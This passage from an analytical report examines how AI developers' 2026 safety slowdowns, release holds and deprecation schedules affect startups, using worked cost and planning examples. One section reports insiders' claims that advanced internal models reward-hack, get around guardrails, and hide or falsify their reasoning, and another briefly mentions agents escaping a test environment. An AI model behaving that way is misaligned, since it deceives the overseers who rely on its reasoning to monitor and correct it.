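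The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that a single failure ruins the file, and that failures are independent. Real failures often cluster. If most of them occur in a few messy files, the agent will complete more than 36% of files at the same average 95% success rate per step, and a better model will raise the completion rate by less than the table shows.

### What six weeks are worth in capability

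Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale, gives a rough idea of how much capability that represents. In September, Epoch reported that the best score on the index had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six weeks is equivalent to about 1.6 points (14 × 6/52). For comparison, Epoch's 11 November newsletter put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record.

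Models improve in jumps, so the 1.6-point shortfall would be an average of short periods with a larger gap and longer periods with none. If each jump is worth five points, the trend implies one about every 19 weeks. A startup whose provider always releases six weeks late would be five points behind for six of every 19 weeks and level for the other 13. A customer might be comparing the startup with a competitor during the weeks when it is behind.

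The estimate of 1.6 points may be too high. It assumes that the old trend would have continued, that the delayed developer would have set the next record, and that the whole delay reaches customers. So far, delays have not clearly reached customers, since new models kept coming out through the autumn. A developer can also make up lost time, or improve an existing model while the next one is delayed. A rival's release can keep the best available score on trend, at least for startups that can switch.

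That figure may also be too low. If the speed-up Amodei described has doubled the index's rate of increase, the index rises 3.2 points in six weeks. Delays could also compound, because developers use each model to help build the next, so a late model may delay its successors even more.

The customs startup couldn't predict how much its agent would improve even from an accurate figure. Nobody has shown how to convert points on a general index into success at a particular job, and the cheating that auditors found suggests that some benchmark gains overstate what customers get. With the next 1.6 points, the agent's success rate per step might rise from 95% to 97%, or not at all.

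A much longer slowdown would be harder to dismiss. If customers got every model a year late, the shortfall would be 14 points, nearly three times the margin by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record.

### What can fill the gap

Startups can often improve a product without waiting for a new model. The customs startup could add a check after each step that catches half of the agent's errors and has the agent try again, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step would then succeed about 97.4% of the time, and the agent would complete 59% of files instead of 36%. A check that caught 63% of errors would help as much as a model that succeeded on 98% of steps. These figures ignore the cost of the checks, and retrying won't always help, because an agent can't take back a declaration it has already submitted, and a model that misreads a form once may well misread it again.

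Companies are getting real improvements this way. According to Dominguez and Tottman, OpenAI now sells access to the software that coordinates the agents in Codex. After one early user started coordinating its agents through this service, its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85. If that score is the share of tasks completed, failures fell by almost half. Early users also reported 60% lower costs per task. The startup Cognition gave its coding agent, Devin, a virtual Mac so that it can run iPhone apps and check that they work. Previously, Devin had to stop once the code compiled.

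OpenAI charges no additional platform fee for its coordination software, so a startup that spent months building its own version may have lost an advantage.

Lower prices, such as the OpenAI discounts that Parekh describes, can also offset a model's delay, and sometimes more than offset it. If the customs startup's model fees fell from $2 to $1 per file, it would break even at a success rate of 95.5% per step rather than 96.3%. At the rate of improvement assumed above, it would get there in about 12 weeks even with the six-week delay, compared with 16 or 17 weeks with neither the delay nor the price cut. But a price cut doesn't help a startup whose customers won't accept an agent that fails half the time.

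Customers can also get more out of the models they already have. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud-storage company Box, thinks teams could produce up to ten times as much if they redesigned their work around AI effectively, according to International Business Times UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026). Levie has a commercial interest in this claim because Box sells software, but if he is even partly right, a startup that helps its customers reorganise has plenty to do before the next model arrives.

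None of this helps a startup whose product depends on something current models can't do. Checks and retries help an agent that usually succeeds, but do little for one that almost always fails.

### Whether the losses exceed the gains

The customs startup can easily calculate its losses from a delay because it knows what it would have sold. The gains are harder to see, and some go to other startups, which keep customers they would have lost to the new product. For startups as a whole, these gains offset some of the harm.

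Startups may also gain from a slowdown if it prevents a serious accident. An accident as serious as Amodei fears could lead governments to impose broader and longer restrictions than the June order that took Anthropic's best models off the market. If that happened, even a startup that badly wants the next model would have been better off waiting six weeks for it. But nobody knows how much a six-week delay reduces the chance of such an accident, and one small startup can't expect to change that chance by waiting.

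A delay of about six weeks would probably cause small losses for most startups and very large losses for a few that are short of cash and close to having a working product. A delay of a year would put many more in that position. It would also give startups threatened by later models a more valuable reprieve, so the overall effect would be harder to judge.

### What founders and investors have said

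Hornstein's mid-September report is still the most direct account of alarm among startups. She also observed that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges had alerted more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington to the risks of AI. That could affect startups regardless of any delay in new models. A hospital whose board has just read about agents escaping from a test environment may take longer to approve an agent, even if the startup selling it uses a model that has been available for a year.

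There seems to be no survey of how many startups share the alarm. Before the slowdown became a public cause, some of their customers had the opposite complaint, that new models were coming out too fast. On 7 September, five days before Amodei's first essay, The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all released major models or updates in the same week. It argued that this put the pressure on whoever had to choose between them.

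Some buyers are also holding back because of cost. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months. Jeff Henry, who heads consulting at Highspring, said that some clients were pulling back until they could prove a return, while others were waiting 12 to 18 months before making major spending decisions. A model arriving six weeks late would hardly affect a startup selling to those clients, but it would immediately affect one whose customers are ready to buy as soon as its agent works.

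Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, reported that many enterprises were being advised to use cheaper, less capable models for now. Das also interviewed Pankit Desai, co-founder and chief executive of the cybersecurity company Sequretek, who did not believe the developers would stop. Desai cited competition, commercial pressure and the possibility that China would carry on without them. He added that improving a technology used to require skilled people, whereas AI developers now need only money for infrastructure, so they have little reason to stop. A founder who agrees with Desai has no reason to change a product plan, which may partly explain why so few have announced changes.

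Others doubted the developers' motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If he is right, startups should expect the developers to put more effort into selling the models they already have. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a slowdown. He advised a San Francisco conference that week to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which cites The Guardian. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train models on, so a slower pace could reduce its sales.

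The founders who have spoken publicly about the developers are more worried about competing with them than about getting models late. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's coding app, Claude Code, had overtaken both Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in revenue. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding startup Amp and has long bought from Anthropic, warned that a single winner in the model race could "push around and stomp their customers". Dylan Field, the chief executive of the design software company Figma, accused Anthropic of being "not consistently candid". Slack and Field spoke before the September pledges, and Monasterio, writing in December, was concerned with Anthropic's stock market listing and expansion. Their comments suggest that some founders would welcome a pause in the developers' expansion, but not necessarily a pause in training.

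No published figures on funding, hiring or product plans isolate the effect of the slowdown. Stripe's index already showed faster growth by mid-September, too early for the pledges to have had much influence. Cahn describes an AI market in steep decline at the end of November, which he attributes to unsustainable spending on data centres and equipment, even as the capabilities he sees as an investor keep improving sharply. If startups raise less money this winter, investors' losses elsewhere could explain it just as well as delayed models could. Postponed product launches would be better evidence if founders said which capability they were waiting for.

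## Planning when nobody knows when the next model will come

Startups waiting for a new model in December 2026 don't know exactly how late it will be. Anthropic has named the earliest month it will start training its next model, but not the month customers will be able to buy it. If a startup knew the model would arrive six weeks late, it could budget for six more weeks.

### A known delay and an unknown one

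Suppose a startup has 12 months of cash and a product it can't sell until a better model arrives. If the model is certain to come in month 8, the startup survives with four months of cash left. If the model is equally likely to come in month 2 or month 14, the average is still month 8, but the startup fails half the time, because it runs out of money two months before month 14. Arrival in month 2 would bring six more months of sales than arrival in month 8, but the startup would have survived in either case.

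An uncertain release date can help a startup. One with six months of cash would certainly fail if the next model were sure to come in month 8, but the uncertain date gives it an even chance of surviving. Uncertainty hurts only the startups with enough money to reach the expected date but not the latest one.

A known date also lets a startup adjust. If it has six months of cash and the model is certain to come in month 8, it can last until then by cutting its monthly spending by a quarter. When the date is unknown, the startup with 12 months of cash can be sure of lasting only if it prepares for month 14, which means cutting spending by a seventh from the start. Half the time, the resulting layoffs will turn out to have been unnecessary.

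### Whether to build around a missing model

The same startup may be able to spend money on a substitute for the model it is waiting for. Economists usually analyse such choices with a theory from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Dixit and Pindyck argued that the simple rule of investing whenever the expected return exceeds the cost fails when investors can't get their money back, don't know how things will turn out, and could decide later. Investors who act now give up the chance to choose with better information, and they should count the value of that chance as part of the cost.

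Suppose the startup can build a workaround for $500,000, such as software that splits a hard task into pieces small enough for current models. The workaround earns $100,000 a month until the new model makes it redundant, which is equally likely to happen in month 2 or month 14. For simplicity, this example ignores interest and assumes that building takes no time.

| Choice | Model comes in month 2 | Model comes in month 14 | Average |
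|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 2 × $100,000 − $500,000 = −$300,000 | 14 × $100,000 − $500,000 = $900,000 | $300,000 |
| Wait two months, then build only if the model hasn't come | $0 | 12 × $100,000 − $500,000 = $700,000 | $350,000 |

Building at once makes money on average, so it passes the simple rule, but waiting is worth $50,000 more. Waiting avoids a $300,000 loss if the model comes early and gives up $200,000 of revenue if it comes late. Each case has a probability of one half, so waiting saves $150,000 on average and gives up $100,000 on average.

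If the model were certain to come in month 8, building immediately would also be worth $300,000, and waiting would lose two months of revenue. This startup therefore does slightly better when the date is uncertain, if it has enough cash to wait.

The advantage of waiting is small, and several things can reverse it, such as a competitor building its own workaround in those two months. The startup should build at once if arriving second would reduce its revenue from $100,000 a month to less than about $91,700. If the competitor would take the whole market, waiting is worth nothing.

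Building immediately is also better if the chance of an early arrival is below 40%, or if more than $100,000 of the work will keep its value after the new model comes. Test cases or a connection to a customer's database might keep their value. Waiting helps only if the startup will learn something in time to act on it. If the possible dates were months 6 and 10, the workaround would make a profit either way, so waiting would not prevent a loss.

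An announced delay can be a reason to build a workaround. Anthropic's next model won't begin pretraining before January, so it almost certainly won't be on sale by early February. If only that model would make a startup's workaround redundant, the startup can practically rule out that happening by then.

But outsiders can't be sure that no other model will arrive first. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining new models and would use the pause to train them further. If so, a new model could go on sale sooner than the announcement suggests.

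### Why safety delays are hard to forecast

Test results can change a developer's schedule overnight. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra on 7 August, based on evaluations from "over the past few days" and a conclusion it had reached only "last night". The company first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and according to Fortune the policy committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold. Startups had long been able to read what would trigger a pause, but they could not have worked out when it would happen, since OpenAI itself apparently didn't know a week earlier.

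The end of a pause can be just as hard to predict. OpenAI gave no end date when it wrote in August that its largest run "remains on hold", and it gave none for its broader pause in September. Both ended within about four weeks, but startups could not have known that from the announcements.

Anthropic set January as the earliest date for pretraining its next frontier Claude model. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by then, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

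The release date would be uncertain even if startups knew exactly when training would start. According to Rojas, Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running models for users) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens indefinitely. These moves could slow several later models even if no one announces a postponement.

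Rojas adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. A customer trying to forecast that release would have had to guess how quickly Anthropic could improve the classifiers.

Whether a developer delays a model can also depend on its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its published rules for managing severe risks, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz found no fixed requirement that a model must meet before release, and read Anthropic's commitment to hold back as applying only while it is in the lead. A startup that accepts this reading would need to forecast the whole race among developers to know when Anthropic might delay a model.

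Reading company documents carefully doesn't solve the problem. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (28 October), Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale and concluded that the company would not pace the frontier on its own. Anthropic announced its delay 33 days later.

Developers may make future slowdowns conditional. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each developer set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text. The developer would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that "labs rarely share this kind of data."

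If developers published these curves regularly, customers could see how close each one was to its next limit. They still wouldn't have a date for the next model, because nobody can schedule a research breakthrough. Loss also doesn't measure whatever reinforcement learning adds later.

### How uncertain releases already were

Startups already had trouble predicting releases before anyone paused training for safety. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date the company may retire each current model. That date is a year after launch, so the list also shows how irregularly new models have arrived.

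| Anthropic's model line | Launch dates | Days between launches |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026 | 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Sonnet | 17 February, 30 June and 28 September 2026 | 133, 90 |
| Fable | 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026 | 84, 69 |
| Haiku | 15 October 2025 and 7 October 2026 | 357 |

The two gaps between Sonnet models differ by 43 days, one day more than the six weeks by which Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run. A startup that relied on Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap line, waited almost a year for a new version. A six-week delay is therefore within the variation that Anthropic's customers had already experienced. Launch dates don't show how much better each model was, though, and a startup waiting for one particular ability may not have got it even after several new versions.

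A serious safety incident could make several developers stop at once, though so far OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed down at different times. Ordinary delays rarely carry this risk. If one developer has trouble with a data centre, its rivals can still release on time, and a startup with a second provider can use their models.

### What providers tell their customers

Risk thresholds give customers some idea of what could hold a model back. The firmer commitments concern models that providers are about to withdraw. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish retirement schedules, with these terms at the beginning of December 2026:

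| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | "At least 60 days' notice" for publicly released models | "At least 6 months" for generally available models, at least 3 months for specialised variants and image models, and as little as about 2 weeks for previews |
| Earliest retirement | "Not sooner than" a year after launch | No general minimum; OpenAI sets a shutdown date when it gives notice |
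| Stated exception | None | "Unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline" |
| Recent example | 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, which retires on 22 January 2027 | 3 months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which shut down on 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI's exception matters most in a slowdown. If the company finds a serious safety problem in a model already on sale, customers may not get six months to move off it. The GPT-4o case suggests they shouldn't rely on the six-month minimum even without an emergency. On a plain reading, OpenAI's terms entitled GPT-4o users to six months, and its schedule gives no reason for the shorter period. GPT-5 got the full six months, although GPT-4o was more widely used in Datadog's records.

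In an edition of *Model Deprecations* from around autumn 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice before retiring a model and gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year ahead. It now gives about a third as much notice. An earliest retirement date also does not guarantee access. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and a White House order issued three days later led it to disable the model.

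Developers can also keep retiring old models while new ones are delayed. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number, so it retires old ones to make room for new ones. A startup using Opus 4.5 must switch to another model by 22 January, when Anthropic may not have begun pretraining its next model. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the replacement. If the startup also wants the delayed model once it is released, it will have to switch and re-test its product twice.

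Startups can usually choose a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. It should behave consistently until the provider retires it, when requests to it will fail. OpenAI also offers model names that it can point at newer versions. These may keep working after an older version is retired, but the startup's product can change without warning.

Customers don't always understand which model names a shutdown notice covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer using the dated version of GPT-5 mini in a live product asked whether the name without a date would keep working. OpenAI's schedule lists both names for shutdown on 11 December.

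Startups that buy model access through another company may have a different deadline. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the last day for Claude Opus 4 on its data platform, 45 days before Anthropic retired the model from its own API. Startups also have to tell their own customers about deadlines. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation software that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date.

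None of this notice helps a startup waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet. Neither provider's schedule has an equivalent for future launches.

### What earlier notice would be worth

In the workaround example, suppose the provider told the startup at the start which month the model would come. If the model were coming in month 2, the startup would build nothing and lose nothing. If it were coming in month 14, the startup would build at once and make $900,000. The average is $450,000, compared with $350,000 if the startup has to wait and see. Accurate notice would therefore be worth $100,000 to this startup, and the provider might have thousands of customers making similar choices.

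Early notice of a delay can matter more to a startup that is short of cash. If the next model will arrive in month 14, a startup with 12 months of cash can last until then by cutting its spending by a seventh, provided it starts immediately. If it learns the date only in month 8, it has four months of cash to cover six months and must cut by a third. By month 11 it would have to cut by two-thirds, and few companies could do that and still have a product to launch.

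Developers can't share dates they don't have, as OpenAI's overnight decision about Astra shows. But they often know things that would help startups plan, such as whether a run has started or what has to happen before it resumes. They have several reasons not to share this information.

Security is one reason a developer might hide a delay. If it announces that a model has dangerous abilities and that its protections aren't ready, it tells thieves what to steal and roughly how long they have before the protections are ready. That is a good reason to keep the details of a weakness secret, but not a strong reason to hide a delay of several months.

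Competition is probably the stronger motive. A rival that knows a developer will have nothing new until summer can offer that developer's customers discounts and long contracts. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave. According to Lotz, both companies have acknowledged that slowing down has competitive disadvantages.

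Securities law complicates private warnings to customers now that Anthropic is a listed company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. In the United States, Regulation FD restricts listed companies from giving important unpublished information only to selected investors, and insider-trading law can apply to people who trade on a tip. A company may still be able to warn customers under a confidentiality agreement, but telling everyone at once is safer because some customers, or their investors, will own its shares.

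Legal rules can also limit public statements. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had filed a draft registration for its share sale, it did not give a price or the number of shares. It cited Rule 135, which restricts what companies may put in such notices.

A public "not sooner than" date for the next generation of models would avoid many of these problems. Everyone would learn it at the same time, attackers would learn little from it, and startups could rule out an earlier release. Rivals would still benefit, but Anthropic accepted much of that disadvantage when it announced that pretraining would not start before January. An expected launch date would help startups more, but it would be more dangerous because it could pressure the developer to release before its safeguards were ready.

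### Precautions and their costs

The most direct protection is more cash. If the startup in the first example spends $200,000 a month, it needs another $400,000 to last until month 14. Raising that from investors who value the company at $8 million, including the new money, would mean selling them 5% of the company. The startup could cut costs instead of selling shares, but if it lays off engineers, it may be slower to use the model when it comes.

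It is easy to decide in advance when to start cutting spending. A founder can write down that if no suitable model is on sale by month 6, the company will cut spending enough to last until month 14. If it has six months of cash left at its current spending rate, making that cash last eight months means cutting spending by a quarter. Keeping to the rule in month 6 is harder, because the model may seem only weeks away.

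A startup that builds a workaround can begin with the parts it would keep after the next model arrives, such as test cases and connections to customers' systems. These parts may bring in less money at first than a complete workaround would, but if the model comes early, the startup will have lost much less than $300,000.

Model retirements take less work to prepare for. OpenAI's API has a field for a model's shutdown date, which software can check automatically, and Anthropic lets customers export a record of which models they use. An engineer might set up regular checks in a day. Private DevOps warns that the usual danger is a forgotten model name in a little-used service.

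OpenAI advises running representative requests on both the old and new models before switching, and comparing the answers, response times and cost. The startup pays for each test twice, and people have to judge the answers if software can't. In some cases OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date, but customers have to ask its sales team, and a small startup may not be able to afford it.

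Keeping a tested backup at another provider takes more work, since the startup has to keep prompts and tests up to date for two models. It protects the startup only when a single company delays or withdraws a model.

A startup that has sold a feature for delivery in June may owe refunds if the model it needs arrives in September. It could instead promise the feature within, say, eight weeks of a suitable model going on sale. But some customers have their own deadlines and will buy from a competitor that names a date, even if that competitor is waiting for the same model.

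## Models that developers use but do not sell

When a developer finishes a model but doesn't sell it, its own staff may already be using the model, which could give it an advantage over startups with competing products. Postponing a training run doesn't create this advantage, because nobody has the model yet.

The *internal-public gap* is the difference between the most capable model a developer's staff use for their work and the most capable model it sells to the general public. Some gap is normal, because developers test models before selling them. A slowdown can widen or narrow the gap.

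### Why a training delay and a release hold have opposite effects

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, lets its staff use it at once, and puts it on sale two months later. Its staff have a better model than its customers do for two months out of every four. The table shows what happens if the developer slows down once, by six weeks.

| Slowdown | Time until the developer finishes another model | Time its staff are ahead of customers | Share of the time they are ahead |
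|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 2 months | 50% |
| Training delay | 5.5 months | 2 months | 36% |
| Release hold | 4 months | 3.5 months | 88% |
| Both | 5.5 months | 3.5 months | 64% |

A six-week training delay and a six-week release hold make customers wait equally long for a model. A startup that competes only with other startups would hardly notice the difference. But if a startup competes with one of the developer's apps, a training delay holds up both companies, while a release hold lets the developer's engineers use a better model than the startup can buy. If the hold lasted more than two months, the developer's staff would move on to a newer model while customers were still waiting for this one.

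Anthropic recently postponed pretraining and paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the pause pushed back some launches. Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. That delay would narrow the gap between the models Anthropic uses and those it sells. Outsiders can't work out the combined effect of these measures without knowing how long each one lasted.

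### What developers have kept inside

The longest hold on record was on Anthropic's first Mythos-class model. Amodei disclosed in October that the company had trained it by February but put it on general sale only in June, according to *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reported that about 150 organisations had a preview from April. They included Apple and Nvidia, which were to use it to harden their software against attack. OpenAI held Astra for a much shorter time. It announced its restrictions on the model on 7 August, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported its release on 3 September.

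Developers also train models they never mean to sell. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent tasks and data generation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions as part of its research. Anthropic found Model 2 noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

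By November the gap had apparently grown. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them, a research version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

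Her sources gave two technical reasons for their concern. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety guardrails. Developers have also relied on a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models.

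The employees were also debating a third option, keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Mills reports that some people favour letting outsiders benefit from these models through the developer's products for business, science and mathematics, without giving them access to the models themselves. This could be worse for startups than any delay so far. A legal-software startup could no longer rent the best model, but a law firm could buy a legal product the developer had built on it.

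Neither company told Mills that it had adopted this plan. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of two large workforces. Several of the sources feared that executives would release too much in pursuit of profit, which does not fit the picture of a company looking for an excuse to keep its best model.

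Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, points out that insiders also use far more computing power than ordinary subscribers. One Anthropic research run produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what someone could get from a $200-a-month plan in that time. The comparison matters less for startups, which can buy tokens through the API. At the current top list price of $40 per million output tokens, the run would cost about $1,240, which a startup could afford if the model were for sale.

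### The suspicion that Anthropic saves its best technology for itself

Startups were already worried about this in June. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it lowered the model's performance on tasks related to building AI software or hardware, at first without telling affected customers. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, the official reason was to stop foreign adversaries and rival AI developers from using the models to improve their own. The Information then reported that developers feared Anthropic might restrict even basic features for AI-powered apps and keep the best technology for products that compete with theirs. After the backlash, Anthropic agreed at least to tell customers when it was serving them a weaker model.

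The same story contained complaints about how Anthropic enters its customers' markets. Anthropic had asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners a few weeks before it launched Claude Design, but then added so many features that the product competed with theirs, and Figma withdrew. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) adds that The Information counted 13 industry-specific tools from Anthropic, and that Anthropic no longer always warned customers before launching a competing product. Anthropic did not immediately reply to PYMNTS.

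Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had predicted in April that model creators would eventually be the only ones with access to the most powerful models, and that everyone else would get smaller models distilled from them, or trained to imitate them. Casado sits on the board of Cursor, which buys from Anthropic and competes with its Claude Code, so he is well placed to judge the question but also has a stake in it.

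### Whether a safety hold gives the developer an advantage

The startups argue that the developer has a stronger model than it sells, competes with its customers, and may use the stronger model to do so. The first claim is true at least some of the time, as with Mythos and Model 2. The second is true of Anthropic and of OpenAI, whose Codex competes with coding startups.

The third claim covers two different practices. One is that a developer could run its own app on the unreleased model. There seems to be no public evidence that either company has done this with a product that competes with startups. A developer that was sincerely holding a model back for safety usually wouldn't do it, because the app would give its users access to the model. The exception would be an app that tightly limits what users can ask for, which is roughly what some of the people in Mills's report propose.

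A developer could also use the unreleased model to build its app. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, so some of that work probably went into products for sale. This advantage is limited. If Claude Code gets a new feature two weeks sooner because a better model wrote it, Cursor has two weeks less to respond, but its customers can still choose the same Claude model that Claude Code's customers use.

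Drug discovery gives startups more cause for concern. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that in August the company was still blocking professional biology and drug-development questions on Fable because of the risk of misuse, so most researchers in those fields could use only its weaker Opus models. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company's biology work had moved beyond computer evaluations. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) confirmed that the company had begun its own drug discovery, including programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

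Anthropic's scientists presumably didn't have to work around those blocks, so a biotech startup competing to find drugs for the same diseases would have had a weaker model than they did, even if Anthropic imposed the blocks purely for safety. But Anthropic was working on drug development with six outside organisations, some of them young biotech companies, so it did not keep all the benefit to itself.

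Competition authorities have a standard test for whether a supplier is likely to shut out customers that compete with it. Under its 2008 guidelines on mergers between companies at different levels of a supply chain, the European Commission considers whether the supplier would be able to shut them out, whether it would have an incentive to, and whether competition would suffer.

A provider can do this if its model is important to the startup's product and no other provider sells one nearly as good. That was probably true of the most advanced security work in the spring. When Anthropic announced the Mythos hold, OpenAI was preparing a similar model that it also meant to give only to a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A security startup that Anthropic turned away had no better alternative. For ordinary coding work in December,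 a provider has much less power, because OpenAI sells a competing top model at the same list price as Anthropic's.

Whether a provider has an incentive depends on what it earns from the startup and what it could earn from the startup's customers. Suppose a coding startup has sales of $2 million a year and spends half of that on one provider's models. The provider makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of model sales and 50 cents on each dollar of sales of its own coding app.

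If the provider keeps a better model for its own app, the startup might lose $400,000 of sales and buy $200,000 less from the provider, which would reduce the provider's profit by $80,000. The provider makes more profit overall if more than $160,000 of the lost sales, or 40%, move to its app. If all of them move, its profit rises by $120,000.

But if the startup moves to a rival provider whose model is just as good, it may keep all its customers, and the original provider loses $400,000 in profit. So even if every lost sale would go to the original provider's own app, withholding the model is profitable only if the chance that the startup leaves is below about 23%. Replit's switch to OpenAI within days suggests that the chance is often higher for coding companies.

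A general release hold also keeps the model from banks, hospitals and other customers that don't compete with the developer. A company that only wanted to weaken its competitors would do better to restrict them alone, so a selective restriction, such as the one on AI development in Fable 5, is more suspicious than a general hold. Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, told Business Insider in *Why Anthropic Freaked Out the AI Industry This Week* (2026) that the Fable 5 restriction "read as a business move" because Anthropic had not aimed it at specific bad actors. The article concluded that the motive was partly safety and partly business.

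Amodei answers such suspicions by saying that safety has cost Anthropic money. In his November essay, he wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but four months without general sales of Anthropic's best model must have cost a lot, and the company's other behaviour also suggests that it wants startups' business. It has cut the price of Fable by a fifth since June, and Anthropic's *Claude Startups* offers up to $100,000 in additional API credits to companies whose investors take part.

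Anthropic could still stop selling its best models. A provider can welcome startups in markets it has not entered and compete with them later, once it has learned which products sell. Semafor observed that when AI developers send engineers to help customers, the engineers come back knowing how those businesses work. Developers would also have less incentive to sell their best models if their own apps came to earn much more than their APIs. The same would be true if OpenAI and Anthropic both held back their best models, because startups would then have less reason to switch providers.

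### One model under two names

Anthropic's main alternative to withholding a model entirely is to sell it in versions with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced this arrangement in June. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but when a classifier detected a request on certain risky topics, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and admitted that the classifier would catch some harmless requests. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5, which went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. The two versions cost the same, as their successors still do.

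Most startups lose little from this arrangement. In results Anthropic published in September, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) noted that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A startup whose agent does similar work might see five more failures in every hundred tasks. The arrangement may also weaken security. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests was against the weaker fallback model.

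Startups in security or biology lose much more, because their main business depends on the blocked requests. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

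The rules for security companies are more detailed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers Mythos at three levels of access.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
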